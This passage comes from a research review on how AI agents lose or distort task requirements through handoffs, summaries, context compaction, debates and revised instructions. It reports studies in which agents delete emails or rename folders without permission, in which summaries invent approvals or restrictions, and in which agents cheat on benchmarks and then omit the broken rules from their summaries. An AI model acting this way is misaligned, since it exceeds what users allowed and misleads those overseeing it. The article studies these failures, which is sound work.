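Chu's agents worked without that kind of pressure, and unsupported approvals appeared in only 0.1% of summaries from Qwen3-8B and 1.3% from gpt-oss-20b. Unsupported restrictions were more common, at 1.2% and 2.4% respectively, so agents don't always err towards going ahead.

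These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Chu counted false statements about permission, not requirements that a summary dropped. The language models that confirmed those statements read only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

False approvals were rare, but they did affect what the next agent did. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary reported it as valid once a maintenance window opened. The next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any run. Across two sets of such cases, the same edit reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, though Chu pooled the sets only after seeing the results.

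*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a third estimate and separates accidental loss of a requirement from deliberate tampering. With structured handoffs and no attacker, the final decision broke one of the user's requirements in 2.8% of trials with gpt-oss-20b and 8.3% with gemma-4-12b, both small models.

Larger models sometimes do much better. In a smaller follow-up panel by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened 2.9% of conditions and took no forbidden actions. With extended reasoning, both rates rose to 17.6%. In *EAIR*, GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the newer models tested, still produced a wrong customer email in 2 of 15 runs.

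Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented tasks with clear rules, and in the vendor experiment the permissions never changed and the agent chose from a short list of actions. Wang and colleagues repeated their measurement on 493 scenarios written by other researchers, which were still partly artificial. The limits survived even less well there, with an average score of 0.28. In a real office, an approval may arrive halfway through the work, or a manager may reasonably decide that a particular review is a formality. An agent then has to distinguish a requirement that someone has lifted from one that only sounds less important in the handoff, and these experiments mostly don't test that harder problem.

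## What repeated rewording does to a text

Most of the changes described so far happened in a single handoff. When a task passes through many handoffs, small losses can add up and may also push the description in a particular direction.

### Losses that add up

In the simplest model, a task has k conditions, and each one survives a rewording with probability q, independently of the other conditions and of earlier rewordings. The probability that all k conditions survive n rewordings is then q^(kn). With five conditions and q = 0.99, this is about 95% after one rewording, 78% after five and 37% after twenty. An agent this careful would do well in a test of one rewording, but after five, more than a fifth of tasks would have lost at least one condition.

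The formula gives only a rough estimate because it assumes that each condition is lost independently. In practice, conditions often disappear together, for example when a summary leaves out the paragraph that contains all of them. If the five conditions are always kept or lost as a group, with the same 1% chance of loss at each step, the task remains intact after five rewordings 95% of the time instead of 78%.

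Task descriptions also differ in how likely agents are to change them. Suppose 5% contain an awkward condition that the first agent drops, while the other 95% are so plain that no agent changes them. A test of one handoff finds 95% unchanged, as before, but now the figure stays at 95% however long the chain is.

Dependence between handoffs can also increase the loss. In the worked example about increasing subsequences, dropping the word "strictly" created an ambiguity that the next agent could resolve the wrong way. The loss rate for one handoff is therefore a poor basis for predicting the loss over twenty.

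### Drift towards the familiar

The formula treats every loss as final, whereas a theory called iterated learning describes what replaces a lost condition. The theory began as a model of how languages change over generations. In that model, each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, works out a language from them, and produces sentences for the next.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) sets out a 2007 result by Griffiths and Kalish about learners who follow Bayes' rule. All the learners share a prior p(h), the probability they give to each hypothesis h before they see any data, and agree on p(d|h), the probability of seeing data d if h is true. Each learner receives data d, samples a hypothesis from the posterior p(h|d), which is proportional to p(d|h)p(h), and generates new data from that hypothesis for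 the next learner. Over many rounds, the distribution of hypotheses converges to the prior, whatever data started the chain.

If the hypotheses at some step follow the prior p(h), the data they generate have the overall distribution p(d) = Σ p(d|h)p(h), summing over h. The next learner's hypotheses then have the distribution Σ p(h|d)p(d), summing over d, which is p(h) again. The distribution therefore stays the same from one step to the next once it matches the prior, and if the chain can move between all the hypotheses, their distribution approaches the prior from any starting point.

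In a handoff, d is the task description and h is the task the agent takes it to describe. If agents behaved like these learners, the task at the end of a long enough chain of handoffs would not depend on the user's request. The probability of ending at any given task would be the probability the model assigned to that task before seeing any description.

In an invented example, the task can be either the original problem, which is unusual, or a more familiar problem that resembles it. At each step, the original has a 5% chance of turning into the familiar problem, and the familiar problem has a 0.5% chance of turning back. If P(n) is the probability that the task is the original problem after n steps, then P(n+1) = 0.95 P(n) + 0.005 (1 − P(n)). Starting from P(0) = 1, this gives P(n) = 1/11 + (10/11) × 0.945^n.

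The table compares this with the formula for five independent conditions:

| Steps | Five independent conditions, all intact (%) | Two-task example, still on the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 78 | 78 |
| 20 | 37 | 38 |
| 100 | 1 | 9 |
| Limit | 0 | 9 |

The rates are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. With these values the two models are almost indistinguishable for twenty steps, but they predict different failures. Under the formula, different chains lose different conditions and end up with different problems. In the two-task example, every chain that fails arrives at the same familiar problem, so several independent chains could agree and all be wrong.

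The 9% limit is the learners' prior probability for the original problem. Learners who consider the familiar problem ten times as likely as the original are ten times as likely to slip to the familiar problem as to return from it. Clearer descriptions slow the drift without changing the limit, but for short chains the speed matters much more. If both rates were a tenth as high, the original would survive 20 steps with probability 91%, although the limit would still be 9%.

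Forgetting can be fast when each message carries little information. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes an earlier result about a chain of learners. Each learner sees a fixed number of sentences with some symbols hidden and must work out which of n languages produced them. The learners stop learning anything new after a number of rounds on the order of log n log log n, so squaring the number of languages only slightly more than doubles the number of rounds.

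### Where the analogy holds and fails

Zhu and Griffiths tested whether GPT-4 behaves like these learners. In one task, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew the next age at random between 1 and the prediction, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds, and did the same for other quantities such as coin flips, film takings and baking times. The chains settled within 11 rounds, and the resulting distributions resembled those other researchers had obtained from people. In the coin task, the estimated chance of heads started at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and mostly moved close to 0 or 1.

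This is good evidence that a model's expectations can come to dominate what a chain produces. But each message was a small piece of random data that kept little of the previous answer, whereas a handoff can include a task description with everything the next agent needs, which that agent can copy.

The theorem also requires learners to sample from their posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes sampling from deterministic decisions, which a model may make instead. An agent that always chose the most probable reading would keep to the original problem while the text still favoured it, and always leave it once the text did not. The theorem's assumption that all learners share a prior may also fail when a chain mixes different models.

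The analogy fits best when the text leaves a gap that the model is strongly predisposed to fill in a particular way. GPT-5 did this in a single handoff when it mistook the title of a new book for that of an older song. The analogy fits poorly when a detail is explicit and arbitrary, such as a person's name or a port number, because the model has no familiar value to substitute for it.

### Telephone games

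Several experiments have copied the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps, with five chains per text. They used six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, which are now old. The agents had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it.

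The researchers looked for attractors, values that a property of the text approaches from many starting points. For each property, they fitted a line that predicts its final value from its initial value: final = I + s × initial. If s is close to 0, the chains end at about the same value wherever they start. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at I/(1 − s), and 1 − s measures the attractor's strength. This method doesn't assume that models have priors. However, even an s slightly below 1 counts as an attractor, so the strengths are more informative than the finding that every combination of model, task and property had one.

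Texts drifted toward particular properties most strongly when agents continued them and least when agents rephrased them. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, but rephrasing mostly preserved how positive the texts were. The direction of change sometimes depended on the model. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

The result after one step also did not always predict the result after many. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

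The study measured only toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. These measures would not detect a change from "at least five" to "at most five", so the results support the idea that repeated rewording pulls a text in a particular direction, but they can't show how often it changes a task.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B to translate passages of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back, 100 times in a row. Another model checked how many of the original facts remained.

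In one passage, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten translations into Thai and back, a bus received a $50,000 fine. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 stayed the same throughout, but nearly all the context that gave it meaning changed.

For news articles, factual accuracy fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French. It did not fall at a steady rate. In the most complex set-up, which sent each text through four other languages and used two models, the factual score was already down to 0.054 out of 1 after ten rounds, and it was 0.04 after 100. (Each of those rounds contained five translations.)

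The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. With Llama and French, the score at a temperature near zero dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. This is probably because a nearly deterministic model soon reaches a text that it reproduces every time. That text still contains any errors introduced in the first rounds.

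A restrictive prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, preserved more facts than a bare request to translate.

A smaller test with 30 news articles is closer to what agents do than translation is, because the models rephrased the text in English and were told to preserve its full meaning. The articles still lost facts over 100 rounds, and chains that mixed three models lost them fastest. All the models in the study had seven to nine billion parameters, so larger ones may do much better.

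### How much the instructions matter

In a telephone game, how fast a message changes can depend on whether the prompt asks for accuracy. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of simulated societies of language models, re-ran a published game with 15 agents. The original prompt told the agents to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that instruction, the messages lost similarity to the starting message significantly faster.

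In a third version, the prompt told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The paper found no statistically significant difference between this version and the one without an instruction. This result does not show that agents without an instruction are as inaccurate as agents told to distort, because the estimated coefficient was larger than for the first comparison (0.044 against 0.011) but much less precise. The score also measured general similarity in meaning, so it could miss a small change to a crucial condition.

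Still, given the first comparison, someone who tests a chain with a prompt that demands accuracy will probably overestimate the fidelity of a system whose prompts don't.

The advertising team that Huang and colleagues studied had no such instruction. A judge model compared each finished advertisement with the original technical report and scored its drift from 1 to 10, where 4 to 6 meant that important constraints were missing and 7 to 8 meant severe inaccuracies. Each product's average score over three runs fell between 5.67 and 7.33 for the five products tested.

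As a measure of bad handoffs, these scores overstate the problem, because the agents' job was to write and polish an advertisement, and a good advertisement leaves out most of a technical report. Some changes would be wrong in any advertisement, such as the rubric's example of calling a product "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools. But the experiment didn't test a single agent writing the advertisement directly from the report, so it can't show how much of the drift came from passing the text along.

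### Chains that carry a task

In the most relevant experiments, one agent passes on a task and researchers check whether the next agent could still do it. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, used invented work briefs with twelve facts each, such as who owns a ticket, the deadline, and a ban on rolling back a database change. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to write out the complete brief again. A program compared the facts in each message with the originals.

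With DeepSeek V4 Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six handoffs in every format tested, and all of them survived in prose when the prompt included an instruction to keep every detail. Asking each agent to analyse the brief before passing it on made little difference. With a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 61 to 82% of the facts survived, depending on the format.

These percentages are for single facts. If losses were independent, a survival rate of 97.3% per fact would leave 72% of twelve-fact briefs complete. But the experiment also shows why independence is a bad assumption. When the small model had to write the brief in JSON, a structured data format, it lost 20% of the facts in the first message. About 75% were left after six handoffs, compared with the 26% that would have been left if it had lost a fifth each time, because most of the loss happened when the model first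 converted the prose.

Zeng also tested whether chains repair mistakes. In chains using the small model, a program replaced one person's name with a different plausible name after the third handoff. Three handoffs later, the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the correct name survived in untouched chains. This was a hard case for repair because no agent could have worked out the right name from the rest of the message. Still, the result suggests that an arbitrary detail's chance of returning to the original is close to zero, even lower than the 0.5% in the two-task example.

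The error also didn't spread noticeably to the other eleven facts. An error in a fact that others depend on might behave differently.

The stronger model's high fidelity seems to depend on the job. Zeng argues that chains collapse when the model is weak or when each stage has to transform the content instead of restating it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) fits this explanation. It tested 19 models on long sequences of edits to documents in 52 fields, including computer code and music notation. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. The damage came from rare, severe errors rather than an even loss of about 1.4% per edit. Editing documents differs from rewording task descriptions, but agents often keep their plans and requirements in files that they edit repeatedly.

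In the student project *A Study on Information Transmission and Transformation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Froemming-Aldanondo, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) sent problems down a branching tree of 80 GPT-4.1 agents and checked whether the messages could still be solved. All 80 attempts gave the correct answer when each agent reworded the problem, but only 38 did when each agent explained it.

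In 39 of the 42 failures, the message no longer contained enough information to solve the problem, often because an explanation had left out a number. The other three produced a wrong answer. This is encouraging, because an obvious gap is less dangerous than an unnoticed change to the problem. However, the 80 messages aren't independent, since one omission near the top of the tree affects every message below it.

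Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, provide the best evidence on how well a task is solved at the end of a chain. They had the same model solve maths problems in several stages and graded the final answer. In one version, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In the other, every stage also saw the original problem. The versions were otherwise identical, so the difference in accuracy measures the loss from relying on handoffs alone.

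The largest difference was for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It solved 15.0% of them when later stages saw only the previous output and 55.5% when they also saw the original problem. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%, so splitting the work into stages lowered accuracy even when later stages saw the original. The gain from seeing the original was statistically clear for 17 of 20 models on this benchmark. A test on another benchmark added a copy of the problem with almost every word blanked out, and this extra text did not improve accuracy.

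Much of the loss came from instructing the first stage to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", which leaves out how the quantities are related. Suppose a problem says that Ana has 12 coins, three times as many as Ben, and asks how many they have together. The answer is 16. But a list containing "Ana: 12", "factor: 3" and "find the total" could also describe a problem where Ben has three times as many as Ana, and the answer would then be 48.

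In a three-stage chain, asking Gemma 3 12B to also list "every relationship stated between them" reduced the performance drop caused by the handoffs from 36.5 percentage points to 7. The same change helped all nine models tested on MATH-500.

In a chain with one handoff designed to lose information, Bu and colleagues showed the original problem to a single stage. With Gemma 3 12B, showing it to the stage just before that handoff lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while showing it to the stage just after raised accuracy by 23.5 points. A chain's loss can therefore come almost entirely from one bad handoff, which a formula with the same loss at every step can't represent.

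These models had at most 24 billion parameters, and the stages had to extract and transform information, so the results don't contradict Zeng's near-perfect relays. Newer small models still lost accuracy (37 points for Gemma 4 12B). None of these studies relayed a programming task and then ran the resulting code against tests for the original description, which would show more directly whether the acceptance set had changed.

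## How a task changes during a conversation

A task can also change without a handoff. Users often give their instructions a piece at a time, correct themselves, or drop earlier requests. These changes are legitimate, so the latest description should be compared with the request as it stands now rather than the original. The risk is that the agent keeps working on an older version. Agents can also cause drift themselves, through the summaries they write, the arguments they make to one another, and the habits they pick up over a long run of actions.

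### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Spreading a request over several messages makes models less accurate, even if the user never retracts anything. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into short pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will get 3 hours.

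Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given all at once. Listing the same pieces in one message preserved 95% of the original score, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Instead, the models tended to answer early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on those answers when more information arrived. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still far below the 93.0 it scored with the full instruction.

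### When the user takes something back

Zhang and colleagues added revisions. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, starts from existing tasks that a program or another model can grade, including maths problems, database queries, tool calls, table captions and summaries. The researchers broke each task into a set of separate requirements, G, and built a history of edits that ends at exactly that set. There are three kinds of edit:

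- Add(g) turns G into G ∪ {g}.
- Delete(g) turns G into G \ {g}.
- Replace(g, g′) turns G into (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

A language model playing the user puts each edit into words. At the end, it asks for the answer without restating the requirements. Because the final requirements in every conversation match those of the source task, the original grader still applies.

Information in a conversation can become outdated in two ways. The user might replace a value, such as by asking for all concerts since 2014 and later changing the year to 2015. Or the user might withdraw a constraint, such as a request for outdoor concerts only. The researchers kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would lower the grade.

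They tested eight models on 125 tasks. In the easy, medium and hard conditions, a requirement could have up to one, three or five replaced values, and a conversation could have up to one, three or five withdrawn constraints. The actual numbers were usually lower. In the hard condition of a larger calibration run, they averaged 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn constraints. The table gives the share of tasks that each model got fully correct:

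| Model | Single turn | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
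| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

All eight models did clearly worse in every condition with revisions than in a single turn. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 74 fully correct tasks to 23.

The single-turn scores look low partly because 42 of the 125 tasks are captions and summaries, which count as correct only if they get a perfect score. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got one, with or without revisions. On the other 83 tasks, it got 79 (95%) correct without revisions and 33 (40%) with them.

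Unclear test conversations may have caused some of the failures, but far too few to explain the drop. When the researchers audited the conversations, they could recover the intended final request in 95% of them.

### Separating revisions from length

Conversations with more revisions are also longer. In the calibration run, they averaged 13 turns in the easy condition and 37 in the hard one. To check whether length alone was the problem, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B a control conversation that stated all the final requirements in the first message. The user then kept confirming that nothing had changed until the conversation had as many turns as the corresponding one with revisions.

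This comparison used the mean score, which gives partial credit. The model scored 0.778 in a single turn, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 with revisions. So a long conversation by itself lowered this model's score only slightly.

However, the control also gives all the requirements at the start, whereas the revised conversations spread them over many turns. Laban and Hayashi's results suggest that this spreading alone can hurt performance, so outdated instructions may not account for the whole gap of 0.265. A control that introduced the final requirements gradually, without revising any, would help to separate the two effects.

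The 21 maths problems were an exception. The control score fell from 0.952 to 0.667, the same as with revisions, so revisions caused no measurable additional loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute the control's failures to the model committing to an answer too early.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, did test different kinds of change separately. The simulated user could reveal a detail late, revise a detail, or switch to a related task that reuses some of the earlier details, such as booking a restaurant after finding one. These are GPT-5.5's scores (%) on three of the four benchmarks:

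| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single turn) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Two late details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 |

The database and search scores come from 100 questions each, so differences of a few points could be noise. Still, two revisions hurt performance surprisingly little. This result seems to conflict with IntentFlux, but the conversations here had only three turns, and the user never withdrew a constraint. A plausible explanation is that models handle an isolated correction well but struggle when outdated and current details accumulate.

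Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request after each turn of maths conversations. It was right 96% of the time with two revisions but only 82% with two task switches. Knowing the current request was not enough to match single-turn performance. When the user's messages restated the exact request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% in a single turn.

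### Why old conclusions outlive their instructions

An obvious remedy for a cluttered conversation is to shorten it. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing systems that do this, Deep Agents and OpenHarness, on the medium conversations. They compared them with StateForge, their own system, which keeps an explicit list of current requirements. All the scores are for Qwen3.5-122B:

| Set-up | Mean score |
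|---|---|
| Conversation with no help | 0.367 |
| Deep Agents (rolling summary) | 0.354 |
| OpenHarness (two-stage compaction) | 0.392 |
| StateForge | 0.467 |
| Exact final requirements added to the conversation | 0.549 |
| Final request in a single turn | 0.778 |

The two shortening systems gave little or no gain. A summary can include both the old value and its replacement, in which case the model still has to work out which one applies.

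An old instruction can also continue to affect the task through conclusions the agent drew from it. Suppose a user plans to travel on Friday. The agent finds that the trains are full, decides the user will have to drive, and starts looking for hotels with parking. The user then moves the trip to Saturday, when seats are available. A summary might correctly give the day as Saturday but keep "hotel must have parking". That requirement no longer applies, but it doesn't look outdated because it doesn't mention Friday.

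StateForge tries to prevent this by keeping a list that marks which items the user stated and which the agent derived from them. After each message, a tracking model updates the list. If the user withdraws or replaces an item, the model also removes the conclusions that depend on it. The system then inserts the list just before the user's latest message. If the agent's answer is in the wrong format, a final check can make the agent redo it.

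The gain of 0.1 over the unaided conversation is statistically clear, but its cause is uncertain. In a re-run that matched the number of model calls and the token budget, a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428. None of the tests isolates the effect of removing dependent conclusions, so this removal is a plausible but unproven explanation for the gain. The score also depends on the quality of the tracker, and it fell to 0.156 with a tracker of only two billion parameters.

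The model scored 0.549 when the exact final requirements were added to the old conversation, and 0.778 when it received the same requirements without that conversation. For tasks like these, starting again with a clean statement of the request would therefore work better than any of the remedies tested. This is harder when the conversation also contains useful work, and someone still has to get the clean statement right.

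In a smaller test, restating the request was enough to make up for the loss caused by revisions. Qwen3.5-122B carried out 100 tasks in simulated services such as delivery and travel booking. Its partial-credit score was 0.697 with a clean request and 0.594 after revisions, but 0.720 if the user restated the final request before the end. It fully completed 19% of the tasks in all three cases, so the revisions affected only how much it got right on the tasks it didn't complete.

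### What compaction leaves out

An agent that compacts its history into a summary runs the opposite risk of losing an instruction that still applies. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that the summary is also a new text in a different voice, which can change what seems settled or important and how much caution seems necessary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that an agent's task can change when the conversation is compacted into a summary. They asked an agent using gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In one of these, the summary left out the instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

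Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Of the 75 that lost it, 28 led the agent to delete emails, compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, perhaps because some summaries already presented deletion as the task.

The researchers then inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations. On average, only 17% survived compaction. Constraints survived much more often in shorter conversations. In one dataset, about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens, but far fewer did at 100,000. Labelling a constraint as important also helped, but with gpt-oss-120b this raised survival only from 9% to 22% under one summarizing prompt and from 24% to 38% under another.

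Many of these conversations were separate chats joined together, so the summarizing model had some reason to treat an old remark as irrelevant. But constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks didn't survive much more often, with at most 28.6% surviving.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 sessions between users and coding agents and found that 81% of 269 user instructions survived the next compaction. The summaries produced by compaction dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

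Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, but may leave out what it needs to continue correctly. An agent can recover many lost requirements by rereading its files. If the user asked for a search box and the agent has started building one, the agent can see that in the code, but it can't tell from the code that the user said not to touch the login page.

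A benchmark score can fail to reflect rules that are lost when a conversation is summarized. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying the original or using the internet, and the implementation had to be original. The first summary dropped about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth dropped about two, even though the summarizing prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Some of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may come from a changing mix of models, because some models summarized more often than others.

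The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction do not explain it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead explain why the rules were lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

Wang and colleagues found that a small model reading only the user's messages could keep a separate list of constraints that captured over 90% of them. When the researchers attached this list to the summary, agents chose the compliant option in 93 to 96% of test questions, compared with about 54% without the list. As described, the list only grows, so it would need something like StateForge's deletions to avoid reintroducing a constraint the user had withdrawn.

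### Debates that move away from the problem

In a multi-agent debate, several agents discuss a problem and try to agree on an answer. The discussion can make the answer worse even when the user changes nothing. To study this, Becker and colleagues had three agents with different expert roles debate for seven rounds. The ten tasks included translation, summarization, multiple-choice questions and following detailed instructions. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B.

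The agents produce an answer after every round, which the researchers score from 0 to 1. If m(r) is the score after round r, then

FOCUS(r) = m(r) − m(r−1).

A negative change in score from one round to the next means the answer got worse. Adding the changes over several rounds gives the last score minus the first, and a negative total counts as problem drift. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is right in the first two rounds of a debate, wrong in the third and fourth, and right again in the fifth, the debate has drifted and then recovered.

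The paper's headline figures show that 76 to 89% of debates on generative tasks drifted at some point, compared with 7 to 21% on high-complexity tasks. In the detailed results, summarization was slightly lower, at 74.6%. The 7 to 21% range covers all seven other tasks, not just the complex ones.

These two ranges are hard to compare. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so its score falls only if the agents abandon a correct answer. The generative tasks use a continuous measure of similarity to a reference text, so a tiny decline counts as drift. Replacing one good translation with another could also lower the score. The 7 to 21% range is therefore better evidence of serious failures.

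The agents recovered their earlier score in 45% of drifting debates about ethics questions but in only 9% of those about translations.

More debates got worse with further discussion than improved. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, 8.7% of debates ended with a worse answer than they had after the first round, and 4.0% ended with a better one. The agents first agreed within two rounds in 99% of cases, but the experiment required them to continue. Much of the drift may therefore come from prolonging debates after the agents had agreed.

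Eight human experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates to identify what had gone wrong, and could choose more than one problem for each. They found a lack of progress in 35% of the excerpts, poor feedback in 26%, a lack of clarity in 25% and failure to comply with the task in 21%. Repeating an argument doesn't lower a score by itself, but agents tend to keep suggesting small changes after they agree, and some of these make the answer worse.

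Only the failures to comply with the task closely resemble framing drift. But the experts saw only the round in which the score fell and the round before it, so they could have missed a misunderstanding that began earlier.

Becker and colleagues tried to correct drifting debates by adding an agent that gives feedback on the discussion. With a weaker model, this prevented 31% of cases, but the method used the correct answers to detect drift. With Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, the feedback agent reduced drifting debates from 49 of 373 to about 40, while repeating the bad round reduced them to about 36. A detector that didn't know the answers caught 57% of cases, but 85% of its warnings were false alarms.

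### Agents that inherit another agent's drift

Goal drift can occur even when an agent's instructions stay in its context unchanged. Arike and colleagues tested this with a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in, but the agent also received news articles and emails favoring the other goal. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to its main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. They were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

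The distance back to the original instruction seems to explain little of the drift. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text, most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's actions with gibberish. The more gibberish the context contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but the explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

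If agents copy what they see in their history, they might also copy another agent's mistakes. Menon and colleagues tested this with newer models in the same simulation. On their own, these models followed the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift, despite pressure to cut emissions. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

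In a similar test, where GPT-4o-mini's history included a temporary goal, many models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks GPT-4o-mini had already bought. This is a practical problem for handoffs because a new agent inherits unfinished work as well as a description. Even if it follows the description, it may not undo what the previous agent did.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly when it was told that its budget included the stocks it already held, but not when this was left out of the prompt. This difference in wording affected other models much less.

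Giving an agent the full history therefore does not fully solve the problems of delegation. An executor with too little context may guess what the user meant, but one with the whole history can treat earlier mistakes as examples to follow. How likely this is depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ordered a queue of patients, most of the same models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. The takeover test in the investment fund used only one drifted history, and another might have been easier or harder to resist.

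An agent's own correct work can have the same effect if the goal changes. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then edited its original instructions to make lower emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently continued their earlier behaviour instead of following the edited instructions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal, and Claude with extended reasoning mostly did too.

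*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three models were more likely to abandon instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy than instructions that supported those values. Violations tended to increase over time, especially when comments in the code argued against the instruction, so an agent that complies early in a session may not comply later.

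## How the receiving agent reads a reworded task

An agent has to interpret a task description no matter how the description arrives. Some agents change their answers when only the wording has changed. Others give the familiar answer even though the task has changed, or accept a teammate's mistaken account of the task.

### Wording that leaves the task unchanged

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They altered words with typos and odd spacing, padded questions with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, and had GPT-4o write paraphrases. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that five of the eight models lost under the worst edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks:

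| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The last column matters most for handoffs, because agents write fluent paraphrases and rarely make typos. Of the eight models, only GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points to paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by standardizing its language. If so, a handoff written by a language model could also make the task easier.

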